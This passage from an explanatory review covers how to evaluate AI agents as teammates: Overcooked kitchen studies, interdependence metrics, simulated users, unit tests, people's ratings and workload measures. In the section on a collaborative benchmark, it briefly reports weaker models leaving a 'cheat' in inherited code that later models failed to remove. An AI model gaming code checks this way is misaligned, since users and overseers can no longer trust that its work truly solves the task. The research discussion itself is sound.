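| DALL-E 2 users | Baseline | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 users | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

The total improvement was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Only half of it appeared when DALL-E 3 was given prompts people had written for DALL-E 2. The other half came from people writing different prompts for the better model, mostly by adding detail. An evaluator could similarly underestimate a new agent by testing it with people who still have their old habits.

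The first inequality fails here because, with the prompts that suited DALL-E 3, the models differed by 0.0164 − 0.0020 = 0.0144, which is less than the measured gap of 0.0164. The difference of 0.0020 could easily be chance (p = 0.56), but there is no sign that DALL-E 2 users found prompts that made up for their model's weaknesses. This may be because they could describe the picture but couldn't take over the weak subtask of drawing it, whereas a kitchen player can fetch a dish themselves.

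People who were better at the task gained less from DALL-E 3. Jahani and colleagues attribute this to diminishing returns, since good users were already close to the best result they could get. Testing only with experts may therefore make a weak agent and a strong one look more alike.

### Tracing one onion

A prompt is easy to rerun on another model, but a player's recorded moves in a kitchen game soon stop making sense with a different partner, who will be standing somewhere else and holding something else. Biswas and colleagues instead examined what the two players did for each other during a game.

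They describe each action in the style of STRIPS, a notation from research on automated planning. It lists an action's preconditions, which must be true before a player can do it, and its effects, which are the things it makes true or false. Here is how an onion might get from a person to the pot in Counter Circuit:

| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Stops being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person puts the onion on the counter | Person holds the onion; counter is empty | Onion is on the counter | Counter is empty |
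| Agent picks up the onion | Onion is on the counter; agent's hands are empty | Agent holds the onion | Onion is on the counter |
| Agent puts the onion in the pot | Agent holds the onion; pot has room | Onion is in the pot | Agent holds the onion |

The person's action makes it true that the onion is on the counter, and the agent can't pick it up otherwise. Biswas and colleagues call such a pair of actions an interdependence. In symbols, it is a pair for which

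add(giver's action) ⊆ pre(receiver's action)

where "add" means the things an action makes true and "pre" means its preconditions. The person is the giver in this example, and the agent is the receiver.

An interdependence is constructive if it meets two further conditions. First, the object has to end up as part of the goal, as the onion does if it goes into a soup that someone delivers. Second, the giver can't later get the object back in the same state, and the receiver can't have held it earlier in that state. Two players who keep passing one onion back and forth therefore score nothing on this measure.

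The rule against circles can exclude useful help. Biswas and colleagues give the example of a nurse in a rescue team who hands a medical kit to a teammate to free up space, then takes it back and treats a victim with it. The kit returns to the nurse unchanged, so the exchange counts as a circle under the rule. They suggest recording that the nurse passed the kit on temporarily, which would count as a change of state.

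### Four agents and four kinds of partner

Biswas and colleagues tested four zero-shot coordination agents from work published between 2021 and 2024, so their results don't cover newer designs. All four agents had learned by playing with a varied set of partners, but their developers had created or used that variety differently:

- FCP is Fictitious Co-Play, which includes untrained and half-trained partners.
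- MEP rewards the training partners for behaving in varied ways.
- HSP gives the partners different preferences about what to do in the kitchen.
- COLE concentrates on partners with which the agent cooperates poorly.

In Counter Circuit, where cooperation is optional, each agent played with four kinds of partner. One was a scripted player that only put onions on the central counter, leaving the agent to pick them up, cook and deliver. The others were a copy of the agent, a simulated person based on recorded human play, and real people. The average scores, rounded to whole points, were:

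| Agent | Scripted partner | Copy of itself | Simulated person | Real person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 36 | 120 | 100 | 76 |
| MEP | 43 | 100 | 140 | 50 |
| HSP | 0 | 120 | 160 | 41 |
| FCP | 0 | 60 | 100 | 23 |

The columns for copies and simulated people should be read with caution because the numbers may not be averages, as Biswas and colleagues describe them. Every number is a multiple of 20, the usual points for one soup, which would be a strange coincidence for averages over many games. An earlier version of the paper presents the same numbers as results of the best-performing teams.

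Even so, the partner makes a large difference. HSP scored 120 points with a copy of itself but none with the scripted partner, which kept putting onions on the counter. HSP could therefore cook and deliver, but it didn't with that partner. Gessler and colleagues saw something similar when plates on the counters left agents stuck in corners.

The agents mostly ignored the scripted partner's onions. COLE failed to use 89 percent of these opportunities, MEP 76 percent, and HSP and FCP all of them. Biswas and colleagues compare the agents with an ideal team in which both players follow the intended strategy. However, the number of constructive interdependencies they list for that team differs between agents, and it is zero for HSP and FCP, which delivered no soup. The number therefore seems to depend on the agents' own scores and isn't a fixed standard.

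People delivered about two soups per game on average with HSP and about one with FCP. They must have done something the scripted partner didn't, either cooking themselves or giving the agent room to cook. The study doesn't show which, but this is the closest it comes to showing people covering for an agent.

The four agents' scores ranged from 0 to 43 with the scripted partner and from 23 to 76 with people, so playing with people didn't bring the scores closer together overall. This doesn't contradict the inequality, which compares adaptation with the behavior that suits the strong agent best. All four agents scored higher with people, so the scripted behavior wasn't the best for any of them.

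### Real people in both layouts

The people in the study were 18 to 31 years old and came from the researchers' university. Almost two thirds had no experience with Overcooked. They played in Counter Circuit and in Forced Coordination, where cooperation is required. Biswas and colleagues counted constructive interdependencies and also the openings that people gave the agent, such as an onion on the counter that it could pick up:

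| Agent | Score, optional | Score, required | Constructive interdependencies, optional | Constructive interdependencies, required | Openings unanswered, optional | Openings unanswered, required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 56.9 | 1.9 | 11.4 | 70% | 38% |
| MEP | 50.0 | 44.1 | 0.9 | 8.7 | 82% | 40% |
| HSP | 41.1 | 60.6 | 1.4 | 12.1 | 81% | 41% |
| FCP | 22.6 | 35.3 | 1.0 | 7.1 | 98% | 37% |

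In the optional layout, teams with COLE delivered nearly four soups per game but had only about two constructive interdependencies, or one for every two soups. If one player had passed every onion to the other, each soup would have involved three. For three of the four agents, exchanges that led nowhere or went in circles were more common than constructive ones.

The correlation between score and constructive interdependence was 0.81 in the layout that required cooperation and 0.19 in the one where it was optional. Squaring these correlations shows that the two measures shared 66 percent of their variation in the first layout and about 4 percent in the second. Biswas and colleagues conclude that the score reliably indicates cooperation only where the task requires it.

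The layout accounts for much of the correlation of 0.81. In Forced Coordination, three onions and a dish have to cross the counter for every soup. Each 20-point delivery therefore involves four handovers, so the number of handovers should be about a fifth of the score. The averages in the table fit this ratio almost exactly. For COLE, 56.9 divided by 5 is 11.4. The higher-scoring teams had more constructive interdependencies because they delivered more soups, which doesn't show that they cooperated better on each one.

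The Forced Coordination layout is still useful to an evaluator because a team can't score without handovers. *Beyond Partner Diversity* includes it among its three test layouts for this reason.

The correlation of 0.19 also depends partly on the layout. Teams in Counter Circuit had so few constructive interdependencies that the number varied little, which limits how strongly it can correlate with the score.

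The averages for the four agents are also more reassuring than the correlation. COLE had the highest score in the optional layout, the most constructive interdependencies and the fewest unanswered openings, while FCP had the lowest score and ignored almost every opening. Across the four averages, score and constructive interdependence correlate at about 0.79. Four agents are too few to establish a pattern, but someone who ranked them by score wouldn't have been badly wrong about which worked best with people.

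The ranking depends on the layout. HSP came third in Counter Circuit, where cooperation was optional, and first in Forced Coordination, where it was required. A developer who tested only in Counter Circuit would have passed over the best agent for Forced Coordination. But the averages come without margins of error, so the order could be partly chance.

The published figures are also inconsistent in places. Biswas and colleagues recruited 36 people, ran a pilot study with 5 and report a final sample of 31, but elsewhere they say the results come from 36 participants. With the scripted partner, MEP's average number of constructive interdependencies is 0.83 in the table and 1.83 in the text. The earlier version has 1.834, so the table is probably wrong. They also say the players' goal was to deliver three soups, but the best teams scored 120 points, which would be six soups at the usual 20 points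 each. These problems don't change the contrast between the layouts, but they are a reason not to rely on small differences between agents.

### What low interdependence can mean

A low number of constructive interdependencies doesn't prove that an agent failed. In Counter Circuit, two copies of HSP playing together scored 120 points with 1.8 constructive interdependencies, and two copies of COLE scored the same with 10.2. No person was there to compensate for HSP. Its two copies seem to have cooked mostly without each other's help, while the copies of COLE passed more objects.

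The same could be true of a person and an agent. If a team delivers four soups with hardly any exchange, the person might have made all four while the agent stood idle, the agent might have made all four while the person wandered about, or each might have made two. The score and the number of constructive interdependencies would be similar in all three cases, but the person would have hidden the agent's failure only in the first.

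Biswas and colleagues warn about the idle agent, but they also attribute many of the high scores to agents working independently, which would mean the agents did a good part of the work themselves. Their main results don't include how many onions each partner loaded or how many soups each delivered, so the idea that people compensated for the agents' failures remains an interpretation. A count of deliveries would help, like the one McDonald and Gonzalez used to show that people's share grew while the team score stayed flat.

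Some forms of compensation should even raise interdependence. If the agent loads the pot and the person plates every soup, each soup depends on both of them. It is unclear whether the measure captures this, because the soup becomes ready through cooking and not directly through a player's action. If it does, the low numbers in Counter Circuit are evidence against this kind of takeover, which would produce at least one constructive interdependence per soup. They fit better with people working around the agent, carrying every onion themselves and leaving it nothing to pick up.

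Unanswered openings are easier to interpret as a failure, but the player may not have meant them as offers. Someone who puts an onion on the counter may only want free hands to fetch a dish. In Forced Coordination, the person on the ingredient side can't put the onion in the pot themselves, so it makes sense to treat every onion on the shared counter as an offer. In Counter Circuit, some of the 70 to 98 percent probably weren't offers.

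That explanation doesn't work for the scripted partner, which only put onions on the counter for the agent to use. The agents still ignored at least three quarters of its openings. So the study is good evidence that these agents were bad at joining in with a partner's plan when they didn't have to, but much weaker evidence that people then did the agents' work for them.

### Simulated people who are too easy to work with

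Testing agents with simulated people is cheaper than recruiting real ones, but it can hide an agent's failures in a different way. In the kitchen study, HSP and FCP scored about four times as high with simulated people as with real ones in the optional layout. If the earlier version of the paper describes the numbers correctly, part of that difference may come from comparing the best simulated games with average human ones.

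*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines a widely used test in which a language-model agent handles customer service for an airline or a shop. Normally a second language model plays the customer. In this study, 451 people played the customer instead, in the same 165 tasks and with the same agent. In one task, the customer wanted to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The study compared these people with 31 language models in the same role.

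The agent succeeded more often with simulated customers than with real ones. Zhou and colleagues found that the simulated customers were too cooperative. They tended to give all the necessary information at the start, showed little real uncertainty, and quietly tried another approach when the agent made a mistake, where a person might have objected. An agent that is bad at asking for missing details can therefore still do well with simulated customers.

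How much this matters depends on the simulator. The researchers grouped the tasks by difficulty and compared the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers in each group. The average difference ranged from 10 to 22 percentage points across the 16 simulators in their main results. Separate groups of real people differed from each other by about 8 points, so the best simulators came close to human results on this measure.

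The final score also left out much of what people noticed. The agent passes the test if the database ends up in the right state, and Zhou and colleagues found that this result was only weakly related to how people rated the conversation. Using a language model's ratings didn't solve the problem, because GPT-5.1 overestimated people's overall rating by 18 percent of the scale.

The evaluator has much the same problem with these customers as in the kitchen, because a partner who makes the agent's mistakes matter less raises a score that is supposed to measure the agent. The cases do differ, since these customers weren't dividing a job with the agent the way two cooks do, and a simulated customer can't do the agent's work for it.

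### Rewarding cooperation during training

If the score is a poor measure of cooperation when cooperation is optional, training an agent only to raise the score gives it little reason to cooperate. Biswas and colleagues point to a known difficulty called a shadowed equilibrium, in which a good joint strategy looks bad while the agents are still learning.

Suppose carrying an onion around the loop is worth 5 points to an agent, while passing it across the counter is worth 8 if the partner picks it up and nothing otherwise. Passing is then better only if the partner picks up more than 62.5 percent of the onions. Early in training, when both agents are still trying things out, the partner might pick up only half. Passing is then worth 4 points on average, so the agent learns to carry its onions. The partner now finds fewer onions on the counter and gets less practice at picking them up.

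Biswas and colleagues tried adding a bonus for constructive interdependence to the usual reward:

r_modified = r_task + α × r_teaming

Here r_task is the usual reward for delivering soup, r_teaming is a bonus that measures constructive interdependence, and α is the weight on that bonus. The study trained FCP, MEP and HSP agents for 5 million time steps, with and without the bonus, using an α of 0.3. Constructive interdependence rose steadily in the agents trained with the bonus and hardly changed in the others. Task reward was about the same for both groups.

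A bonus like this could teach an agent to pass onions that it would be quicker to carry. The rule against circles stops two agents from collecting the bonus by passing one onion back and forth, but it doesn't stop needless handovers of onions that end up in a soup. Task reward stayed about the same, so the extra exchanges apparently made the teams neither more nor less productive. The published results are training curves, so we don't yet know whether agents trained this way would pick up more of the onions that people leave for them.

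## Measuring the agent apart from the person covering for it

A team score combines the agent's work with whatever the person did to make up for its failures. Separating the two takes at least one more measurement, and the easiest to get is the same person's score when playing without the agent.

### Playing without a partner

In the kitchen model, a person alone makes 20 soups in 400 seconds. Subtracting those 20 from the team's total shows how much the team gains from having the agent there:

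| Agent | Team's soups | Person alone | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast at both subtasks | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Slow at delivering | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Stands in a corner | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Gets in the way | 16 | 20 | −4 |

The person makes 20 soups alone, so a team total of 20 means the agent added nothing to the total. This baseline shows when an agent does nothing or gets in the way, but it misses the slow deliveries in the second row because the person covers for them. The slow deliveries show up when each agent plays alone, with the capable agent making 20 soups and the slow one making 8.

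People also get faster with practice, as they did in the Lego experiment, so half the participants should start alone and half with the agent.

The task also has to be one that a person can finish alone. In Forced Coordination, a person alone scores zero, so even a poor agent seems responsible for every soup. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (Asiala, McCarthy and Huang, 2023) describes a more suitable task, Blocks World for Teams, in which players fetch colored blocks from several rooms and drop them off in a set order. One player could probably finish it alone, but less efficiently than a team.

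### Counting who did what

Bishop, Burgess and colleagues (2020), in *CHAOPT*, proposed a way to count each player's work in Overcooked! 2, a commercial version of the game. They count "productive chef actions", which are steps that help to complete an order, such as preparing an ingredient, plating it, serving the plate or washing a dirty one. From these they calculate the chef role contribution:

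contribution = person's share of productive actions − partner's share

If the person does 30 of the team's 50 productive actions and the agent does the other 20, the person's share is 20 percentage points larger than the agent's (60% − 40%).

Nine people tried the game, each with a skilled experimenter as partner. One of them was falsely told that the partner was a program. Asiala and colleagues note that the commercial game can't connect to a real agent.

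The participants' contribution rose over the first three levels. But the third level puts the players on separate rafts, and the participant usually had the raft with most of the equipment for cooking, plating and delivering. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that it's hard to separate a player's ability from the effect of the layout.

A single total can also hide a weak subtask. In the kitchen model's best arrangement, the person makes 40 deliveries and the agent loads 40 pots, so their contributions are equal even though the agent never delivers anything. *Gaze-informed signatures of trust and collaboration in human-autonomy teams* (Ries, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2025) compared clumsy, rigid and adaptive agents in Overcooked and found that people and the adaptive agent contributed more equally. Those more equal contributions could likewise hide a weak subtask. Evaluators need to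 count each subtask separately to see whether an agent avoids one.

Counting subtasks also helps when teams rarely finish anything. *In View or Out of View?* (2026) tested three versions of a robot cook with 12 people. With the two less successful versions, teams delivered no dishes and one dish in total, which barely distinguishes the versions, but they completed an average of 3.17 and 5.67 subtasks, respectively.

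Even counting the agent's deliveries separately doesn't show why it made few or none. If the agent delivers none of the soups, it may be unable to deliver, or the person may have reached every soup first. The agent that McDonald and Gonzalez tested made a shrinking share of its team's deliveries, although it could deliver plenty of soups when it worked alone. Once a person has settled into delivering, the agent's count can stay at zero even after its developer has fixed the problem.

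It helps to count the agent's opportunities as well. Suppose an opening is a finished soup that waits for at least five seconds while the agent's hands are free. Then

response rate = openings the agent takes ÷ all openings

An agent that takes 2 of 20 openings is probably bad at delivering or doesn't respond to finished soups. If the person collects every soup within two seconds, there are no openings, and the rate is rightly undefined because the agent had no chance to deliver.

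### Partners who refuse to cover

An evaluator can create those chances by pairing the agent with a partner who never does the subtask being tested. In the kitchen model, a partner who only loads pots restores the full gap of 30 soups between the capable agent and the slow one. Repeating the test for each subtask shows where the agent is weak.

The partner can be a program or a person following instructions. A person's behavior is closer to real use, but some people may find it hard to leave a finished soup in the pot. A program will leave it there every time, as the scripted partner did in the study by Biswas and colleagues. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* also tested agents with scripted partners with strong preferences about what to do.

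A low score with such a partner doesn't prove that the agent lacks the skill. HSP, for instance, delivered nothing with the partner that Biswas and colleagues scripted but did well with a copy of itself. The failure with this partner still matters in practice, but the evaluator has to find out what caused it.

Partners who attempt every subtask are a poor choice for this test because they can cover for the agent. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) includes a kitchen where an agent joins three such programs, which hardly coordinate. This tests whether the agent can recognize that the others aren't helping and work independently, but the other three can still deliver even if the agent never does.

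### Layouts that force the weak role

Walls can also stop a person from covering for the agent, as in Forced Coordination. If the agent does much worse on the cooking side than on the ingredient side, or the reverse, the results show which group of subtasks is weak, but not which subtask in the group. For example, an agent that never plates and one that plates but never delivers both score zero on the cooking side.

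*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation* had each volunteer play 24 games, three with each of four agents in each of the two positions. The researchers also slowed the agents to roughly human speed, which makes contribution counts easier to interpret because a fast agent can reach most of the work first and make a capable person look passive.

These layouts can make an agent look worse or better than it is. Many kitchen agents learn in a single layout, so they may fail in another because it is unfamiliar. An agent that delivers when nobody else can may stop delivering in an open kitchen where a person might do it.

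### Testing one situation at a time

Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, took a method from software engineering. Programmers write unit tests, which feed a program an unusual input and check its output. Knott and colleagues did the same with kitchen situations, including these:

| Situation | Response that passes |
|---|---|
| A finished soup is on the counter | Pick it up and deliver it |
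| The agent is holding an object it doesn't need | Put it on the counter |
| The partner is blocking a dispenser | Take the object from a counter instead |
| The agent is in the partner's way | Move aside |
| The partner stands still | Take over the partner's subtasks |
| The partner moves at random | Take over the partner's subtasks |

They ran 50 trials with slightly different starting positions and scored the agent by the proportion it passed. They had first tried testing agents with real people, but people played so differently from one another that they would have needed a huge sample to learn much.

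No agent trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65 percent on the tests. Test scores also often didn't match the agents' average reward across 20 simulated partners. When training games started from situations recorded in human play, agents generally passed more tests, but their average reward stayed the same or fell. A developer who looked only at reward would have seen no reason to make this change. Training with a mixture of two kinds of simulated people, instead of one kind, raised reward but hardly changed test scores.

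These agents were from 2021. In 2025, Gessler and colleagues also found that more varied starting situations helped, and in their experiment, scores with unfamiliar partners rose too.

In a unit test, a person can't cover for the agent, and the test can show that the agent has a skill even if it never uses that skill beside a person. But Knott and colleagues included only situations with one obviously correct response. For example, they kept cases where the partner is holding a dish and the agent should fetch an onion, but left out cases where the partner's hands are empty and fetching either could be right. The tests therefore provide little evidence about how an agent acts when the players have to settle who does what.

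Passing a test doesn't always show that an agent has the ability being tested, either. The tests with idle and random partners should require an agent to remember what its partner has been doing, but a hand-designed planning agent with almost no memory scored 75 percent on them.

### What people's ratings add

Evaluators can also ask people what the agent is like to work with. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) did this with 241 people and eight agents, using the cooperative card game Hanabi. Players build sequences of cards without seeing their own hands, so they depend on a limited set of hints from their partners.

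Each person played four games with one agent and four with another, then rated each on teamwork, trust, predictability and similar qualities. The researchers compared the combined rating with the score the person and agent achieved, and with measures taken from games between agents. One of the eight agents played at random, so they calculated the correlations with and without it:

| Measure | All agents | Without the random agent |
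|---|---|---|
| Score with people | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Score with a copy of itself | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Score with unrelated agents | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Variety of the agent's actions | −0.09 | 0.30 |
| How well one player's action predicts the partner's next one | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| How often the agent discards a card it knows is playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |

An agent's score with people predicted its ratings less well than several measures taken without people. When the random agent was excluded, the score with people accounted for only about 4 percent of the variation in ratings. Players reacted badly to moves that looked irrational, such as throwing away a useful card, even though these moves were rare.

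The ranking of the other measures is less certain. Each measure from games between agents has one value per agent, so these correlations rest on eight agents, or seven without the random one, however many people rated the agents. The researchers also fitted a curve instead of a straight line for the strongest measure, which may have given it an advantage. Siu and colleagues doubt that people would value varied actions as much in a repetitive job such as manufacturing.

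Hanabi also prevents the behavior that causes masking, because a player can't take the agent's turn. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), which used data from 409 people to develop questionnaires about cooperation, notes that Hanabi can only be played cooperatively. *In View or Out of View?* let people do kitchen work themselves, and 10 of its 12 participants gave their top ranking to the version that performed best, which stayed within their view. Ratings may or may not follow the score, and neither identifies the agent's weak subtask.

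### A scripted teammate for language models

The newest agents talk, use software tools and work in larger teams, so a kitchen test covers little of what they do. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tests 19 language models on its Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark, a set of 240 tasks drawn from sources such as accident reports, clinical cases and coding problems.

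Each task has three versions:

1. The model works alone with all the facts.
2. It works in a team where the scripted teammate behaves well.
3. The scripted teammate causes a problem, either by pushing for something unsafe or by needing help with its own part.

The teammate's lines are fixed. Other language models label each reply from the tested model, for instance as agreeing or objecting, and the label determines which line the teammate says next. Code checks the final result. In some tasks, the model takes over someone else's session. In the second version of these tasks, the model starts the job itself, and in the third, it starts from a weaker model's flawed work.

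A model's score counts only the tasks that it solved alone, so if it failed one of them in the team, lack of ability is an unlikely explanation. This addresses an ambiguity also found in the kitchen, where a low delivery count may or may not reflect lack of ability.

Gemini 4 Argon scored highest at default settings, with 76.6 out of 100. Every model scored 20 to 47 points lower when the teammate caused a problem. The flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed at least 93 percent of the tests on resisting unsafe pressure and on reporting misconduct. They passed 73 percent of the tests that required helping without being asked, while models with downloadable weights averaged 16 percent.

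One of these tests has the model schedule operations for the next day. A colleague's list puts a patient with a latex allergy fourth, although the unit's rules require this patient to go first. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the list and had the patient moved. GPT-6 Astra never opened the list, although it could solve the task alone. Among six models examined more closely, 88 of 91 such failures happened because the model never noticed that it needed to act. When a model did notice, it acted in 73 of 76 runs.

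The flagship models were also worse at repairing another model's work than at doing the job from the start. They passed 97 percent of the tasks when they started from scratch and 81 percent when they inherited a weaker model's session. In 44 of their 56 failures on inherited coding tasks, the weaker model's cheat was still in the final code.

Because the benchmark leaves out tasks that a model can't solve alone, a high score doesn't mean the model has no weak subtasks. An evaluator studying how people compensate for a model's weaknesses needs the excluded tasks too, since a person would have to do the work there. The benchmark also used scripts and language models as teammates, so the results don't show how models behave with people.

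### Whether to score the team or the agent

In *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue that the field relies too heavily on testing AI systems alone. Benchmarks influence what developers build, and a benchmark that pits an AI system against a person rewards systems that replace people. It gives little credit for asking good questions, admitting uncertainty or adapting to a partner. They cite Bansal and colleagues (2021), who found that improving a system's own accuracy can make the team perform worse, because people find the system harder to predict.

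They would judge the team by its results, by effects on the person such as learning and mental effort, and by how well the partners work together. To limit the cost, they propose testing systems alone first, then with simulated people, and finally with real people once a system is close to deployment.

This is a good argument when we are deciding whether to give people a particular agent. If people will reliably deliver the soups, a team that makes 40 is worth having, even if the agent delivers slowly. We can't decide this from the agent's solo score, as the benchmark's drops of 20 to 47 points show.

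But the developer can't learn from the team score what to fix, and the employer can't learn from it what will happen when the person is busy. The two agents that reach 40 soups with a person make 20 and 8 without one. Kulveit and colleagues mention a real measure with this problem, the length of the longest tasks that people successfully complete with Anthropic's models. Users choose suitable tasks, correct the model's output and do some subtasks themselves, so the measure includes their work.

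Kulveit and colleagues want to keep standalone tests, which they say answer a different question, so their disagreement with most current practice is about emphasis. But their proposed measures don't record who did which subtask, and one could reward masking because it credits a team for recovering from mistakes even if the agent makes them all and the person fixes them.

### A test procedure

None of the studies described here combined all these measurements. An evaluator with a kitchen agent could do so in six steps:

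1. Have people play alone and with the agent, in varying order, and have the agent play alone. This exposes an agent that adds nothing or gets in the way.
2. During the team games, count each player's subtasks and the openings the agent had. This exposes subtasks that the person has taken over, whether or not the agent is bad at them.
3. For each of those subtasks, pair the agent with a partner who refuses to do it. If the score collapses, the person was masking a failure. If the agent does the subtask well, the person had probably just been getting there first.
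4. Put the agent on each side of a divided kitchen. This exposes subtasks that it fails even when nobody else can reach them.
5. Start the agent right before the failed subtask, for example holding a dish beside a finished soup. If it still fails, it probably lacks the skill. If it succeeds, the trouble lies in noticing the need, getting into position or dealing with the partner.
6. Ask the people from the first step to rate the agent. This exposes an agent that scores well but that people would rather not work with.

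## How compensation changes the person's workload

A test can show that a person is covering for an agent without showing how much effort this takes. For example, two teams can serve the same number of soups while the person in one team rests half the time and the person in the other never stops.

### The same soups for twice the work

In the kitchen model so far, customers took every soup the team could make, so a useful agent increased the number of soups served. Now suppose that only 20 orders arrive during the 400 seconds. Each soup still takes 20 seconds of a person's work, 10 to load and 10 to deliver. The person works for 200 seconds if an equally able agent makes half the soups, and for 400 seconds if the agent is idle, but customers get all 20 soups in both cases.

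The table adds two agents that never deliver. It assumes that a person who makes whole soups finishes each one before starting the next.

| Agent | Soups served | Person's working time | Person's switches between loading and delivering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally able, makes half the soups | 20 | 200 s | 19 |
| Loads in 10 seconds, never delivers | 20 | 200 s | 0 |
| Loads in 40 seconds, never delivers | 20 | 300 s | About 20 |
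| Idle | 20 | 400 s | 39 |

An evaluator who counts soups served can't tell these agents apart until customers order more. With 30 orders, the four teams would serve 30, 30, 25 and 20 soups.

A person can take over a weak subtask without doing more work. If the agent loads pots quickly but never delivers, the person delivers 20 soups and loads none, which takes the same 200 seconds as making ten soups from start to finish. The person's working time goes up only if the agent does too little in return. A person who only delivers also never has to switch between subtasks, but has to watch the pots that the agent filled.

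### Four kinds of load

Besides working and switching, a person may have to watch the agent and direct it. One of these four loads can rise while another falls, so each needs its own measure.

Working time is the easiest part of workload to measure, because a recording of the game shows how long the person spent on each subtask. The recording also shows how often they switched, but not how hard they found the switching. Researchers can study that by comparing games with and without switching. In *REVELIO* (2025), people played Overcooked! 2 with one cook and no time limit, then with one cook under time pressure, and then with two cooks that they switched between, rating their workload after each level. The third level also adds a second cook to plan for, so a higher rating wouldn't be due to switching alone.

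A record of someone's actions shows little of the time they spend watching the agent. To study this, researchers can track where people look, or give them a second task and measure how well they do it while working with the agent. *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robot* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2021) used a second task with people operating a robot remotely. Operators did better on that task and had a lower workload when both they and the robot's control system could start a change of control than when only they could. In a test with a physical robot, however, the operator and the control system sometimes competed for control.

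Researchers can measure the work of directing an agent by counting the commands people give and the questions they answer. These counts leave out the time people spend deciding what the agent should do.

Researchers usually measure how heavy the work feels with a questionnaire called the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. It covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how successful people think they were. *Beyond Partner Diversity* uses a version with a 1-to-7 scale and questions such as "How mentally demanding was the task?" In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), people filled in the questionnaire after each game with one of three kitchen agents. Each game lasted four minutes, or 2,400 time steps, compared with 400 or 600 steps in many earlier studies.

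None of these questions covers switching, watching or directing separately. A high rating for mental demand could come from any of them, and the total could stay the same if the person works less but watches more.

The question about success can also make the average workload score misleading, because feeling successful lowers it. Suppose two people cover for an idle agent and both rate the other five scales at 60 out of 100. One serves every order and gets a load of 10 on the success scale, while the other falls behind and gets 80. Their averages are about 52 and 63, although they reported the same effort. Because the average can make a person who compensates well seem less burdened, it is better to look at each scale separately.

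### Telling an office robot what to do

The clearest evidence on directing comes from a simulated office that Salikutluk and colleagues tested in 2024, where boxes of books, documents and trash arrive. The person and the agent, which looks like a robot, work on opposite sides of a counter. Only the person can pick up documents and only the agent can pick up labels, so completing a folder takes both of them. Either one can sort books, throw away trash or answer the doorbell for the next delivery. Each folder or book earns 5 points and each piece of trash earns 1.

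Fifty people played three eight-minute rounds each, with ten people assigned to each of five versions of the agent. The versions differed in what the agent did when it ran out of work or noticed something more urgent:

- With no initiative, it ignored the urgent job or stood idle until the person gave a command.
- With low initiative, it asked what to do.
- With moderate initiative, it suggested an action and waited for approval.
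- With high initiative, it acted and told the person what it was doing.
- The adaptive agent moved between these levels. For example, it brought a label if it was confident about the color the person needed, and asked if it wasn't.

| Agent's initiative | Average score | Average commands from the person | Agent's messages per round | Messages the person answered or accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
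| None | 206 | 30 | 0 | – |
| Low | 197 | 31 | 73 | 27% |
| Moderate | 203 | 19 | 38 | 66% |
| High | 211 | 16 | 5 | 15% |
| Adaptive | 220 | 17.5 | 21 | 42% |

The agents with little or no initiative were in effect bad at choosing their next job, so people chose for them. People gave these agents about 30 commands, compared with 16 to 19 for the others, a statistically significant difference. Scores did not differ significantly between the agents. Salikutluk and colleagues think that people could reach a high score by more or less controlling the agent by hand.

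With ten people per version, the study could easily have missed a real difference in scores. Teams with the high-initiative and adaptive agents did accept significantly more deliveries. But an evaluator who saw only the scores could hardly tell that some people gave nearly twice as many commands as others.

Counting only commands makes the moderate agent look easier to direct than it was, because people also accepted about 25 of its suggestions per round, and each one took some reading and a click. The study also reports total interactions, defined as commands plus answers. For the high-initiative agent, however, the average total is 8.4, which is less than the average of 16 for commands alone. The two measures are therefore inconsistent and shouldn't be combined.

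The low-initiative agent sent a message about every seven seconds, and people left almost three quarters of the messages unanswered. Many said they missed messages because they were concentrating on their own work. Some were also reluctant to reply because they had to move a hand from the keyboard to the mouse. An agent that asks for help whenever it is unsure may therefore get little help, because the person has to stop working to give it.

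The researchers had deliberately made the agent misjudge some label colors. When the high-initiative agent handed over wrong labels, only three people threw any away, ten in total. Otherwise, people overruled the agent or changed their own plan to use the label, for instance by preparing a document of that color next. These workarounds caused short delays and only sometimes reduced the number of folders completed, so that number would not reflect most of them. But people still had to notice the wrong color and think of a new plan.

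People didn't always prefer to be asked first. One participant wanted the agent to bring labels even if they were wrong, and another wanted to know the color in advance so they could choose a matching document. Participants also wanted the agent to answer the doorbell every time, because they liked not having to think about it. If the agent had answered only sometimes, they would have had to keep listening for the bell.

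The study measured commands, replies and people's opinions of the agent, but didn't use a workload questionnaire. People directed some agents much more than others, but the study doesn't show how tiring they found this.

### Watching and keeping pace

How work feels can depend more on which subtask a person does than on how much. Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025), in *Fitts' List Revisited*, had 26 people remove simulated damage from a surface with a tool on a robot arm. The job had two subtasks, steering the tool over the damage and pressing it down. The researchers assigned these to the person or the robot in every possible way, so this was not compensation, but it does show how the division of labor affects each part of the NASA-TLX. The table gives the median ratings, from 0 to 100:

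| Scale | Person does both | Person steers, robot presses | Robot steers, person presses | Robot does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 60 | 29 | 37.5 | 28 |
| Time pressure | 65 | 51.5 | 28.5 | 12 |
| Effort | 68.5 | 50.5 | 61 | 13 |
| Frustration | 24 | 29 | 66 | 10 |

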